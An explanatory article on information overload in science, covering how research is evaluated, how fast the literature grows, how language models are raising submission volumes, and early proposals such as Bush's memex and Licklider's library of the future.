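# Information overload in science and proposals for machine-assisted evaluation of research

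## What judging a piece of research involves

Information overload in science occurs when relevant work arrives faster than its intended readers can find, read, judge and combine it. Scientists and futurists have complained of it since the 1940s, and many proposed machines as the remedy. Early proposals were for devices that would store papers and retrieve them on demand. Recent ones involve large language models, which are programs that learn from very large quantities of text to produce text themselves. These models can draft a report on whatever paper a user supplies.

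Evaluating research involves several jobs, which different people do, sometimes years apart. Suppose, for example, that a team at a regional hospital recruits 200 patients who are recovering from hip surgery. The team randomly assigns half of them to a new exercise programme and half to the usual care. Over the next six months, 18 patients in the exercise group fall, compared with 30 in the other group. The team concludes that the programme prevents falls and sets out to publish a journal article, which is a written account of the study's methods and results in a periodical whose editors select what appears there.

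### From manuscript to article

Writing up research is slow. *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance* cites a study of clinical trials in which the median time from the end of a trial to the first submission of its main results was 10 months. The team can then reach readers early by posting a preprint, a version made public before any journal has reviewed it. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026) describes the check that a paper gets at arXiv, a well-known preprint repository that opened in 1991, as a quick once-over. Anyone can find a preprint as soon as it is posted, though perhaps nobody outside the team has judged it.

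At the journal, an editor reads the manuscript first. PLOS Medicine has salaried staff editors who work with a board of outside experts, and it looks for articles that will interest clinicians and policymakers who don't specialise in the topic, according to its *Journal Information* page. For the hip trial, the editor therefore considers whether a family doctor or a health ministry would care about the result. This is a judgement of importance, meaning whether a valid result would matter to other work or to practice, and the editor makes it before anyone has established that the result is valid.

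Most rejections come from editors, before outside review. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that of every 100 submissions to a journal, editors reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30, though they call these figures speculative. The share rejected without review can be higher at prominent general journals. Groves and Abbasi (2004), in *Screening research papers by reading abstracts*, reported that editors at The BMJ rejected 60–70% of original articles this way, and warned authors that an editor might use only the abstract, the short summary at the start of a paper. The decision can also be quick. *JAMA review time*, a page from Manusights, a company that sells services to authors, quotes the medical journal JAMA's own median of 2 days for a first decision without outside review.

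If the hip trial survives, it goes to peer review, which *Scientific sinkhole* defines as evaluation by a group of experts in the appropriate field. The editor invites researchers to write reports on it. The BMJ's editors say that nearly everyone they invite has published on related topics, often reaching different conclusions from the authors under review. Referees are usually unpaid, and many decline. In a study of 5,013 manuscripts at JAMA Network Open, summarised by the Boston hospital Mass General, referees accepted fewer than 40% of invitations, although the share was 67% for manuscripts about COVID-19. Those who accepted sent their reports after about two weeks.

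The referees mainly judge validity, which means whether the paper's conclusions follow from its evidence or argument. Here they would ask how the team drew lots, how many patients dropped out, and whether the people counting falls knew who had done the exercises. One referee may calculate that if the programme had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 18 against 30 about one time in twenty, and may ask the authors to tone down their conclusion. The referees do all this from the manuscript, without meeting the patients, and they rarely redo the measurements.

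Aczel and colleagues estimate that each referee report takes six hours, based on surveys in which referees estimated their own time. They assume that an accepted paper needs three reports, two in the first round and one after revision, for a total of 18 hours of expert work. The editors then make the decision, with the referees' advice. When the editors of The BMJ were criticised over a paper they had rejected, they wrote that the responsibility was theirs and that it was inappropriate to blame the referees. They acknowledged that they might have turned away a gem, as they had before.

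Those 18 hours are part of a process that takes several months. *Biomedical journal speed and efficiency*, a survey of authors, found that the median clinical trial took 6 months from first submission to acceptance and 7 to publication. The wait can be longer at a surgical journal, which is where the hip trial might appear. JBJS (2026) reports that in 2025 papers took an average of 107 days from submission to acceptance and another 118 from acceptance to publication. More than half of that delay came after acceptance, and an instant referee would not have shortened that part.

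### After publication

Once the article is published, readers have to find it. Retrieval means finding the works relevant to a question, without judging whether they are right. A physiotherapist in another country whose patient keeps falling might search MEDLINE, a large index of medical articles. If she types "exercise" but the article uses the term "postoperative mobilisation", she may never see the trial.

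Researchers who find a paper may cite it because they relied on its result, because they think it is mistaken, or because it belongs in a list of earlier work. A citation count is therefore an indirect measure of a paper's validity or importance.

Another team may attempt a replication, repeating the study with new data to see whether the result recurs. This is very useful when luck would produce the original difference one time in twenty, because rereading the article can't supply new patients. But replication is slow, since the second team needs its own 200 patients and six months of follow-up. *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance* cites a study of clinical trials in which the median time from a trial's end to publication was 23 months. At that pace, the answer would appear roughly two and a half years after the last patient joined,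 and the publishing process doesn't require anyone to attempt the replication. A failure to repeat the result would not settle the matter at once either, because the second hospital's patients might be older or its therapists less practised.

There may eventually be a dozen trials of exercise after hip surgery, some of which disagree. A systematic review combines them by a method fixed in advance. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* lists the usual steps: a team runs searches, removes duplicates, screens titles and abstracts, obtains and screens the full texts, extracts the data, synthesises them and writes the report. The purpose is to condense many works into a shorter account that a reader can use in their place. A physiotherapist can then read one review in an evening, but can rely on it only if the reviewers found the right trials and judged them properly.

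*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 publications of medical reviews. On average, a review involved five people and took 67.3 weeks from its registered start to publication. The searches found between 27 and 92,020 studies, and the teams kept on average fewer than 3% of them. Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort because academics fit such work around other duties, but the paper also cites time logs from specialists at a private company, whose median was 1,110 hours per review. The largest share of those hours went on searching for, retrieving and assembling the material before any analysis began. Designing the search seems to take little of this time. In *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, the median time for a librarian's standard tasks on a review was 18.5 hours, so most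 of the labour is presumably in sorting the search results.

Later estimates are no shorter. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 11.5 months from start to submission and 16.2 months from start to publication. The teams had planned on 6.8 months to submission. Research continues in the meantime, and one analysis of 100 systematic reviews, which *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance* also cites, found that 7% were out of date on the day they were published.

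These timings don't include the time it takes to understand why a result holds. A review could establish that exercise programmes prevent falls without anyone knowing why. The exercise may strengthen patients' legs, or the benefit may come from a therapist who visits weekly and notices hazards such as a loose carpet. A hospital that copies the programme without knowing the reason might cut the visits to save money and lose the benefit. Researchers and clinicians work out such explanations through further experiments, lectures, textbooks and arguments with colleagues, with no set schedule or end date.

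### Two cases in which the jobs came apart

Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, published in the 1860s, are the standard example of good work that nobody used. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who directed his government's wartime research, cited them in *As We May Think*, a 1945 essay for The Atlantic. He called the existing methods of transmitting and reviewing research "totally inadequate for their purpose" and wrote that Mendel's laws of genetics were "lost to the world for a generation" because the publication did not reach the few people capable of grasping and extending them. If that is right, a failure of retrieval held back a paper that was valid and whose importance later became plain.

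Bush gives the case a single sentence, though, and asserts the cause without arguing for it. The paper would have been neglected just as long if botanists had read it and seen nothing in it. A better index would not have helped them, because they would have failed to understand the paper or to see why it mattered. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the neglect alone does not show which is true.

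The opposite case is a paper that everybody found. In March 2020 a group based in Marseille reported in the International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents that hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malaria drug, reduced the amount of virus in COVID-19 patients, and that the antibiotic azithromycin strengthened the effect. The group recommended treating patients with both. *COVID-19 Research*, an article on the risks of hurried science in the pandemic, lists the study's flaws, including a very small sample, no randomisation and missing patients. According to the article, the group submitted the paper on 16 March and the journal accepted it on 17 March, which left little time to check its validity.

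Better evidence arrived within weeks. *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that on 5 June 2020 the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had shown no mortality benefit for hospital patients, and stopped enrolling people to receive it. Saib, Amara and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of efficacy of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin in patients hospitalized for COVID-19*, likewise reported no benefit from combining the two drugs. Neither study strictly replicates the Marseille work. RECOVERY counted deaths, whereas the Marseille group had measured virus. Saib and colleagues looked back at patients whom doctors had already treated, which is a weaker design than assigning treatment at random. Both studies are more direct evidence against the advice to treat people than against the virus measurements.

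The journal retracted (formally withdrew) the paper only in December 2024. ABC News' *Journal pulls scientific paper that popularized hydroxychloroquine as COVID-19 treatment* (2024) cites ethical and methodological issues as the reasons. By then it had become one of the most visible papers of the pandemic. Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026) lists 3,168 citations before the retraction and 56 after it, the second-highest total for any retracted paper. Some of the researchers who cited it were surely objecting, and the count does not separate them from those who believed the result. The count does show that a great many researchers had found the paper and thought its question worth writing about.

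Retraction doesn't reliably stop a paper from being cited, either. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in the Lancet, which suggested a link between childhood vaccines and autism, had 643 citations before its retraction in 2010 and has had 1,154 since, by Retraction Watch's count. Bad studies also get into reviews and summaries, where readers are less likely to notice them. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) reports an analysis that found 61 systematic reviews, all in highly cited journals, that included at least one retracted study. Anyone who relied on one of those reviews instead of the original studies was also relying on its writers' judgement of whether those studies were valid.

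Editors now judge papers that machines have helped to write. In Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence at Northwestern University, says that he and a team evaluated about 500 submissions to one journal in 2025, and that a fraction of them seemed obviously machine-generated. Someone still has to find such papers, decide whether they are right and whether they matter, combine them with other research and understand them. Which of these jobs can a machine take over, and how would anyone know that it does them well?

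## Whether scientific output has outgrown its readers

The case for giving any of these jobs to a machine usually starts from the claim that people can no longer keep up with them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The amount of published research grows exponentially, which means by a roughly constant percentage each year.
2. The amount that one person can read stays about the same.
3. Specialisation and filters, such as journals and indexes, do not make up the difference.
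4. So a growing share of research goes unread, or reaches nobody who judges it.

In the early 1960s, scientists, librarians and government advisers argued that scientific output was outgrowing its readers, as did the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who likened science to a channel of limited capacity. Anyone with a good index can test the claim about growth, but the claims about readers are harder to test, and most of the disagreement is about them.

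### How fast the literature grows

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, did most to make the growth claim famous. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he plotted the total number of scientific journals founded since the first ones appeared in 1665. The total reached about 100 early in the nineteenth century, 1,000 by mid-century and 10,000 by 1900, a tenfold rise every fifty years. He included journals that had since closed, so the curve overstates how many were in print at any one time.

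Growth of this kind is easier to grasp as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size. Setting that equal to 2 gives

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold rise in fifty years works out at 4.7% a year, so Price's journals doubled about every 15 years.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price predicted that the growth of science would follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first but flattens as it nears a ceiling. He pointed out that the number of scientists was growing much faster than the population, and that if both trends held there would eventually be more scientists than people. He thought growth would soon begin to slow, if it had not already.

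Sixty years later the literature is still growing. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) fitted models to the yearly number of publications in four large databases (Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic) and estimated an overall growth rate of 4.1% a year. At that rate the literature doubles about every 17 years, which is slightly slower than Price's rate. But 4.1% is an average over the whole history of modern science, and the best-fitting models divided that history into four or five periods with different rates.

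The answer also depends on what one counts. In an earlier paper from 2015, Bornmann and Mutz counted how many works from each year later papers had cited, and found growth of 8–9% a year since the Second World War, a doubling time of eight or nine years. This method leaves out uncited works. It probably also exaggerates recent growth, because older works have had longer to drop out of reference lists. In *The strain on scientific publishing*, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) counted articles indexed in Scopus and Web of Science and found 47% more in 2022 than in 2016. That is 6.6% a year, or a doubling in just under 11 years, although an index can also grow by adding existing journals. All of these counts show growth, with doubling times ranging from 8 to 17 years.

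### Readers multiply too

By Price's account, the number of scientists was growing about as fast as the number of papers, and scientists are the people who read papers. Suppose there are N scientists, each of whom writes w papers and reads r papers a year. Together they write wN papers and do rN readings, so the average paper gets r/w readings, regardless of N. If everyone writes 2 papers and reads 200, the average paper gets 100 readings whether the world has a thousand scientists or a million. The same goes for peer review, because a larger community submits more papers but also has more referees. Growth in the number of scientists therefore does not by itself explain the overload.

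The number of papers per scientist seems to have held fairly steady for most of the twentieth century and may have risen in the last ten years or so. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, found that scientists put their names to more papers than they used to, but that each paper also has more co-authors. The increase disappears when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. For the more recent period, Hanson and colleagues report that the number of articles rose by 47% while the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all.

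Even if reading kept pace with writing, each scientist would read a smaller share of the literature as the number of scientists, N, grew. One scientist reads a share r/(wN) of each year's papers. With the numbers above, that is 10% in a world of a thousand scientists and 0.01% in a world of a million, although each paper has a hundred readers in both cases.

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the panel that wrote *Science, Government, and Information* (1963) for the US President's Science Advisory Committee. According to the panel, a basic scientist who finds it too hard to follow a neighbouring field "imperceptibly narrows his interest" to the matters on which he can stay informed. The size of a specialty therefore adjusts to what its members can read. Because basic scientists could keep up with their shrinking fields, the information problem seemed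 remote to many of them even while it alarmed librarians.

The panel thought the harm would appear between fields. Science could break up into "a mass of repetitious findings" or, worse, into specialties that contradict one another without anyone noticing. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In most pairs the two fields have nothing to do with each other, but the panel believed that the points of contact were increasing even as specialties narrowed. It gave the example of a physiologist studying weightlessness for the space agency. The results would matter to other physiologists who work on the sense of movement, but the panel saw no reason to expect them to read the space literature. Engineers could not avoid the problem by narrowing their interests, because someone designing a rocket has to use whatever knowledge the rocket requires, and the customer will not excuse a failure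 because the relevant finding was in another field.

The panel gave a convincing account of how overload could exist without anyone feeling it, but supported it with argument and gave no count of repeated findings or missed contradictions. Missed contradictions would be especially hard to count because nobody has noticed them, but repetition is easier. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, describes a biomedical study of 3,465 papers based on NHANES, an American health survey with publicly downloadable data. The study classed 411 of the papers, about 12%, as effectively redundant. Those papers all drew on the same dataset, so repetition occurs even where the earlier work ought to be easy to find.

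Some repetition does no harm. The panel observed that squaring a number is quicker than looking up the answer, but that even a well-equipped laboratory would look up the melting point of lithium fluoride rather than measure it. Replication is also repetition, and there is too little of it. Repetition is wasteful when a team repeats expensive work without knowing it has already been done, then presents the result as new.

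### How much one person can take in

The panel also cited a survey by the indexing service Biological Abstracts, which suggested that the average biologist could scan journals, titles or abstracts covering about 5,000 papers a year, or about 20 every working day. Looking at 20 titles a day is plausible, but it only tells the biologist which papers to read.

The best-known figures on how many articles academics read beyond the title and abstract come from surveys that Carol Tenopir, Donald King and their colleagues have run in the United States since 1977. Scientists reported reading about 150 a year in 1977. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) puts the 2012 figure at about 22 a month, or 264 a year, at roughly half an hour each, down from 27 a month in 2005. Respondents estimated from memory and may well have overstated their reading, but the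 same bias presumably affected every round of the survey.

So the premise that reading capacity is fixed is false as stated. Capacity rose by about three-quarters over 35 years, partly because people spent less time on each article, and then stopped rising. At 4.1% a year, the literature would have quadrupled over the same period. A weaker premise, that reading grows much more slowly than the literature, is enough for the argument.

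Scientists can carefully assess fewer papers than they can read. Aczel and colleagues estimated that a referee's report takes six hours, and at that rate assessing 264 papers would take 1,584 hours, most of a working year. Nobody checks everything they read that carefully, and most readers rely on others to have done the checking. The 1963 panel tried to work out how much time a scientist should give to other people's work. Its calculation suggested that a theorist would be most productive spending half his time creating new results and half digesting others' work and communicating his own. The panel presented this as a speculation to be checked, and admitted that it had made little progress on how much communication is enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon later described the same scarcity as a general principle, that information uses up the attention of the people who receive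 it.

### Evidence of harm

If a field produces more than its members can absorb, new ideas should become established less easily as the field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this effect in about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations, covering 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. They compared the number of papers published in a subject each year with how the subject's citations were distributed.

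Citations were more concentrated in larger fields. When electrical and electronic engineering was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7%. The share going to the less-cited half fell from about 44% to just over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly from year to year, and new papers rarely joined it by gradually gaining attention.

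Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption. For a given paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works it cites, let j be the number that cite both it and some of those works, and let k be the number that cite only those works. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A score near 1 means later researchers cite the paper instead of its predecessors, and a negative score means they usually cite both. In years when a field was large, a smaller share of its new papers scored above zero. Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who face too many papers may recognise only work they can relate to something famous, and new ideas may arrive so fast that none holds attention long enough to spread.

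The patterns fit the overload argument, but they don't establish it. Fields mostly grew over the same decades in which search engines began ranking papers by citations, which would concentrate attention even if nobody were short of time. Papers also cite more works than they used to, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the paper being scored, which lowers D. And a field may keep citing its old landmark papers because they are right. At most, the data show that large fields replace their leading papers slowly. Showing harm would also require evidence that better papers were available and that researchers passed over them.

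Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People can respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams, and he found all three trends among American inventors. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that Nobel prizewinners and famous inventors began producing their major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

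Longer training has other possible causes, such as queues for permanent jobs and grants. Jones also describes a different burden from the panel's, which was the flow of new papers. His scientists struggle to learn what is already known, and a good textbook can reduce that burden by leaving out superseded work, but it can't help them keep up with last month's papers. His work bears most directly on the claim that specialisation fails to make up the difference. He argues that specialisation and teamwork help, but that they leave each person able to do less alone and require team members to spend time explaining things to each other.

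### Three reasons for doubt

People complained about having too many books long before science grew exponentially. Ann Blair, a historian at Harvard, collects their complaints in *Too Much to Know* (2010). The Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a harmful abundance of books in 1545, and medieval compilers made similar complaints before printing existed. Scholars coped by making indexes, collections of excerpts and reference works. If scholars in every century have felt overwhelmed and still coped, feeling overwhelmed is poor evidence that anything has gone wrong.

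Blair's history is a good argument against predictions of collapse. It is a weaker argument against the claim that overload is a burden, since the old remedies took labour, and somebody had to read the books to excerpt them. The complaint could also have been true each time. People read as much as they can and then notice how much is left, so we should expect them to complain at any volume above their limit. Blair's history suggests judging overload by how much work the remedies take and what readers lose by using excerpts, more than by how loudly people complain.

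Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and early researcher on machine translation, denied that there was a crisis. His paper *Is Information Retrieval Approaching a Crisis?* appeared in 1963, the same year as the panel's report. Price's own arithmetic supports him. If scientists multiply as fast as papers and keep to manageable fields, a chemist in 1963 had no more trouble keeping up with her reading than a chemist in 1930. The panel would reply that a chemist can keep up with her reading and still miss a result in physics that contradicts hers. Neither side had measured how often that happened. Bar-Hillel was probably right about the daily experience of most researchers, and it's reasonable to ask anyone who claims a hidden harm for examples.

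In a 2008 talk called *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure*, the American writer Clay Shirky objected that the problem is inadequate filtering rather than volume. Printing was expensive, so publishers had to choose what to print, and readers benefited from their selection. The internet removed that expense, so publishers no longer had to be selective. On this view, readers need a replacement for publishers' selection rather than less information.

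Filtering works well for sorting papers by subject, since a computer can discard a million irrelevant papers as easily as a thousand. It works less well for judging validity, because it depends on referees, who are themselves short of time. Doubling the number of manuscripts doubles their work, so filter failure and excess volume are the same problem unless the number of referees also grows or each of them can do the job faster.

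### What language models change

All the reassuring arithmetic assumes that the number of papers per scientist, w, stays roughly constant, but language models could raise it. If w rises by 20% while people read as much as before, the average paper gets 17% fewer readings and each scientist has to do 20% more refereeing.

The sharpest growth is at conferences on artificial intelligence, where researchers publish full papers and organisers recruit thousands of reviewers for each round. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 489 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025. ICLR itself reports 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) lists 12,107 submissions to ICML, another machine-learning conference, in 2025 and 24,371 in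 2026. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* that CHI, a conference on the design of computer systems for people, had 3,182 submissions in 2023 and 6,730 in 2026.

These figures are for submissions, so a rejected paper may be counted again at other conferences. ICLR has not become more selective as submissions have grown. *Catalyst Papers* puts its acceptance rate between 26% and 33% for 2017–2025, and the organisers give 27.4% for 2026. The number of accepted papers has therefore grown too, reaching 5,355 in 2026, more than ten times the number submitted in 2017.

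The number of reviewers has grown too, much as Price's puzzle would suggest. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where submissions doubled from about 15,000 to more than 30,000. The programme committee grew faster, nearly tripling to over 28,000 people, so there were more members per paper than before. Biswas and colleagues worry that recruiting so widely brings in less experienced reviewers. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICLR began requiring every submission to have an author who registered to review in 2025. It also reports that ICLR reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers have expressed less confidence in their judgements. These changes cannot be attributed to volume alone, because the new rule and a trial of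 machine feedback on reviews fall in the same years.

In ICLR's 2026 round, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) puts the load at about five papers per reviewer in two weeks. At six hours per review, each reviewer would do 25 to 30 hours of unpaid work in those two weeks.

Some of the growth would probably have happened without language models, because artificial intelligence was already a booming field. Samsun Knight's *Flooded Gateways* (2026), which Wang and colleagues summarise, estimates that ICLR's submissions were growing by 25% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 59% a year afterwards. By the doubling formula, the doubling time fell from about three years to a year and a half. The size of the jump depends heavily on the baseline. From 489 submissions in 2017 to the 3,422 that Chen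 and colleagues give for 2022, growth averaged 48% a year, and from 2022 to 2026 it averaged 55%. The acceleration is modest when the early years are included, but high percentage growth was to be expected in those years because the conference started small.

#### Do authors write more with a language model?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how individual authors' output changed after they began using language models. It covered 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences), excluding the core areas of artificial intelligence. The researchers trained a detector to recognise machine-assisted abstracts and treated an author's first flagged abstract as the moment of adoption. They then compared output before and after adoption with that of similar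 authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, output was higher by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

The increases were largest, at up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English as a second language. Some of the extra papers may therefore report work that would otherwise have taken longer to appear, which benefits science even if it gives researchers more to read.

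Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper can produce an apparent rise in output where there was none. Suppose a detector flags each paper with probability p. The chance that it flags at least one of n papers in a month is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which grows with n, so an author's first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The month before has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. Output afterwards looks high by comparison even if the author's habits never changed. In the simplest version of their model, output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so a detector that flags 30% of papers at random would produce an apparent increase of 43%.

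They then tried it on real authors. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was on average as large as with the detector. The detector also showed a rise, though a smaller one, on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the effect was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. In one new test, they used separate periods to date adoption and measure output. Authors whom the detector had flagged in 2023 produced 17% or 25% more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on earlier years showed no rise. This comparison has no control group, so the figure includes any general growth in preprints between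 2022 and 2024. Another test, whose control group included later adopters, gave an increase of about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound.

Most of these new estimates are well below the original 36%, though all are above zero. Neither side claims to have measured the causal effect of language models, since researchers who adopt them may already have been about to write more. A rise of 7% to 25% among adopters seems the safest reading for the period up to June 2024, when the data end. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so it would be unwise to project that range onto 2026.

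#### What the extra manuscripts are like

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, including papers it later rejected, and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to early 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Submissions rose by 42% between January 2022–November 2023 and January 2024–November 2025. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so this is not a clean comparison of submissions before and after its release. The number of submissions with little or no machine-written text fell over these years, so the increase came from submissions with more of it.

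Of the 473 manuscripts that scored above 70% on the detector for machine-written text, editors rejected 70% without review, compared with 44% of those that scored below 15%. They invited revisions of only 3% of the high-scoring manuscripts, compared with 12% of the low-scoring ones. Referees received 144 of the high-scoring manuscripts, about 6% of everything the journal sent out for review after ChatGPT's release. The extra work from these manuscripts therefore fell mainly on the editors who do the first screening.

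When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, those with more machine-written text did no worse with editors than the others. The tools may therefore not make papers worse, and perhaps authors whose papers were already unlikely to succeed use them more. Incentives seem to matter too. Business schools that began publishing more in a set of listed journals after a 2005 ranking also increased their machine-assisted submissions by more than similar schools did.

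The effort of writing used to be a filter of the kind Shirky describes. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a reviewed journal or conference among preprints without signs of machine help, but with a worse chance among machine-assisted ones. A busy editor can no longer take fluent, sophisticated writing as a hint of care. Alongside the NHANES count, Wang and colleagues describe a more worrying demonstration, in which someone used a language model to produce three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each. All three stayed below the threshold at which similarity software raises a warning.

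Selection already shows signs of becoming less accurate. In a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions, Knight finds that acceptance has become a weaker predictor of later citations. He suggests that reviewers are giving each paper less attention and that polished writing no longer helps them tell strong papers from weak ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure, and recent papers have had little time to collect them.

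The same models might also help readers. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Google and Microsoft's Bing after Bing added a chatbot in February 2023. Compared with Google's users, Bing's opened more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations. This runs against the pattern Chu and Evans found in large fields, where attention concentrates on papers that are already famous, though readers who open a less familiar paper still have to judge it.

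Some publishers now limit how many papers an author can submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes two cases. In July 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal whose submissions had tripled in a year, introduced a yearly quota for each author after its editors noticed individuals submitting four to six papers within a week or two. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which still allows 24 a year, far more than most scientists have ever written. The quotas are meant to reduce the screening left to others, on the assumption that authors know which of their manuscripts are best and will submit those first.

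## Machines and middlemen for finding and condensing the literature

Submission quotas are meant to slow the supply of papers. Most earlier proposals were meant to help readers cope with that supply, either by retrieving relevant papers or by condensing many papers into a shorter account that readers could read instead. A perfect search engine would show a physiotherapist every trial of exercise after hip surgery within a second, but she would still have a dozen papers to read and judge.

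### A desk full of linked documents

In *World Brain* (1938), the English novelist H. G. Wells called for a permanent encyclopaedia that specialists around the world would keep up to date, with microfilm copies for anyone who wanted them. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, proposed in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that a central service should send scientists individual papers in their own fields instead of whole journals. Both men wanted new institutions, whereas Bush, in his 1945 essay, proposed a desk that would let one person store and search a private library on microfilm.

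Bush called his machine the memex, a desk with a keyboard, screens on top and the owner's private library inside on microfilm. He expected film to improve until a million volumes fitted into one end of a desk, and he calculated that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the machine. The owner could call up a book by typing its code and turn the pages with a lever. Bush regarded all of this as conventional. He considered it essential that the owner could tie any two documents together, so that one would lead straight to the other.

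His example is a man who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. The man builds what Bush called a trail:

1. He finds a sketchy article in an encyclopaedia and leaves it on one screen. He then finds a relevant passage in a history book and puts it on the screen beside it.
2. He chooses a name for the trail, writes it in a code book and types it in. Pressing one more key joins the two documents. Each now carries the trail's code word and, in dots that a photocell can read, the index number of the other document.
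3. He adds more documents in the same way, along with notes of his own. When the elasticity of the materials turns out to matter, he starts a side trail through physics textbooks and tables of constants.
4. Years later, a friend mentions how people resist useful inventions. The man calls up the trail, which shows that the Europeans never adopted the better bow. He photographs the whole trail and gives the copy to his friend, who links it into a trail in his own memex.

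Bush preferred trails to indexes because an index files each document in only one place, unless someone makes duplicates. To find a document, a reader has to work down from class to subclass by cumbersome rules, then return to the top to find the next one. People remember by association, going directly from one thing to another that it suggests. In the memex, a document can belong to any number of trails, so the same history book could belong to one trail about elasticity and another about stubbornness.

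But a trail helps only after somebody has built it. The man researching bows found his first documents by browsing, and the machine never suggested a link. An old trail also wouldn't include anything published since its owner finished it. Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers" to build trails for other people, which would shift the labour to specialists rather than remove it. He acknowledged that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". The friend who receives the trail still has to read the documents and decide whether they are right.

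Links between web pages are the closest thing in common use today to the memex's joins, but they work in only one direction, while a join is visible from both documents.

### A library that answers questions

Twenty years later J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, asked in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) what a library might be like in the year 2000. He estimated that the world's libraries held about 10^14 characters, counting each work once, and that the total was doubling every 15 to 20 years. About 1% of this was what he called solid science and technology, which left out popular accounts, ephemera and work by unqualified people. Divided among a thousand subfields, such as information theory, it came to a billion characters each, or a thousand books of 200 pages.

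Someone reading 250 words a minute, or about 1,500 characters, would need 11,000 hours to read a billion characters. Reading for 1,000 hours a year, half of a working year, they would finish in eleven years. By then, at Licklider's growth rate, the subfield would be about half again as large.

Computers had the opposite problem, because they were fast enough to be useful but their memories were far too small. The largest fast memory of the time held almost 10 million bits. Licklider assumed that this capacity would double every two years, and predicted that memory would hold the solid literature of one subfield in 1985 and that of all science and technology in about 1996. The second date should be 2005 under that assumption, because the whole literature is a thousand times larger than the subfield's and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 20 years. He was still right to treat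 storage as a temporary obstacle. His estimate for the whole literature, 10^13 bits, is 1.25 terabytes, which one large server can now hold in its working memory.

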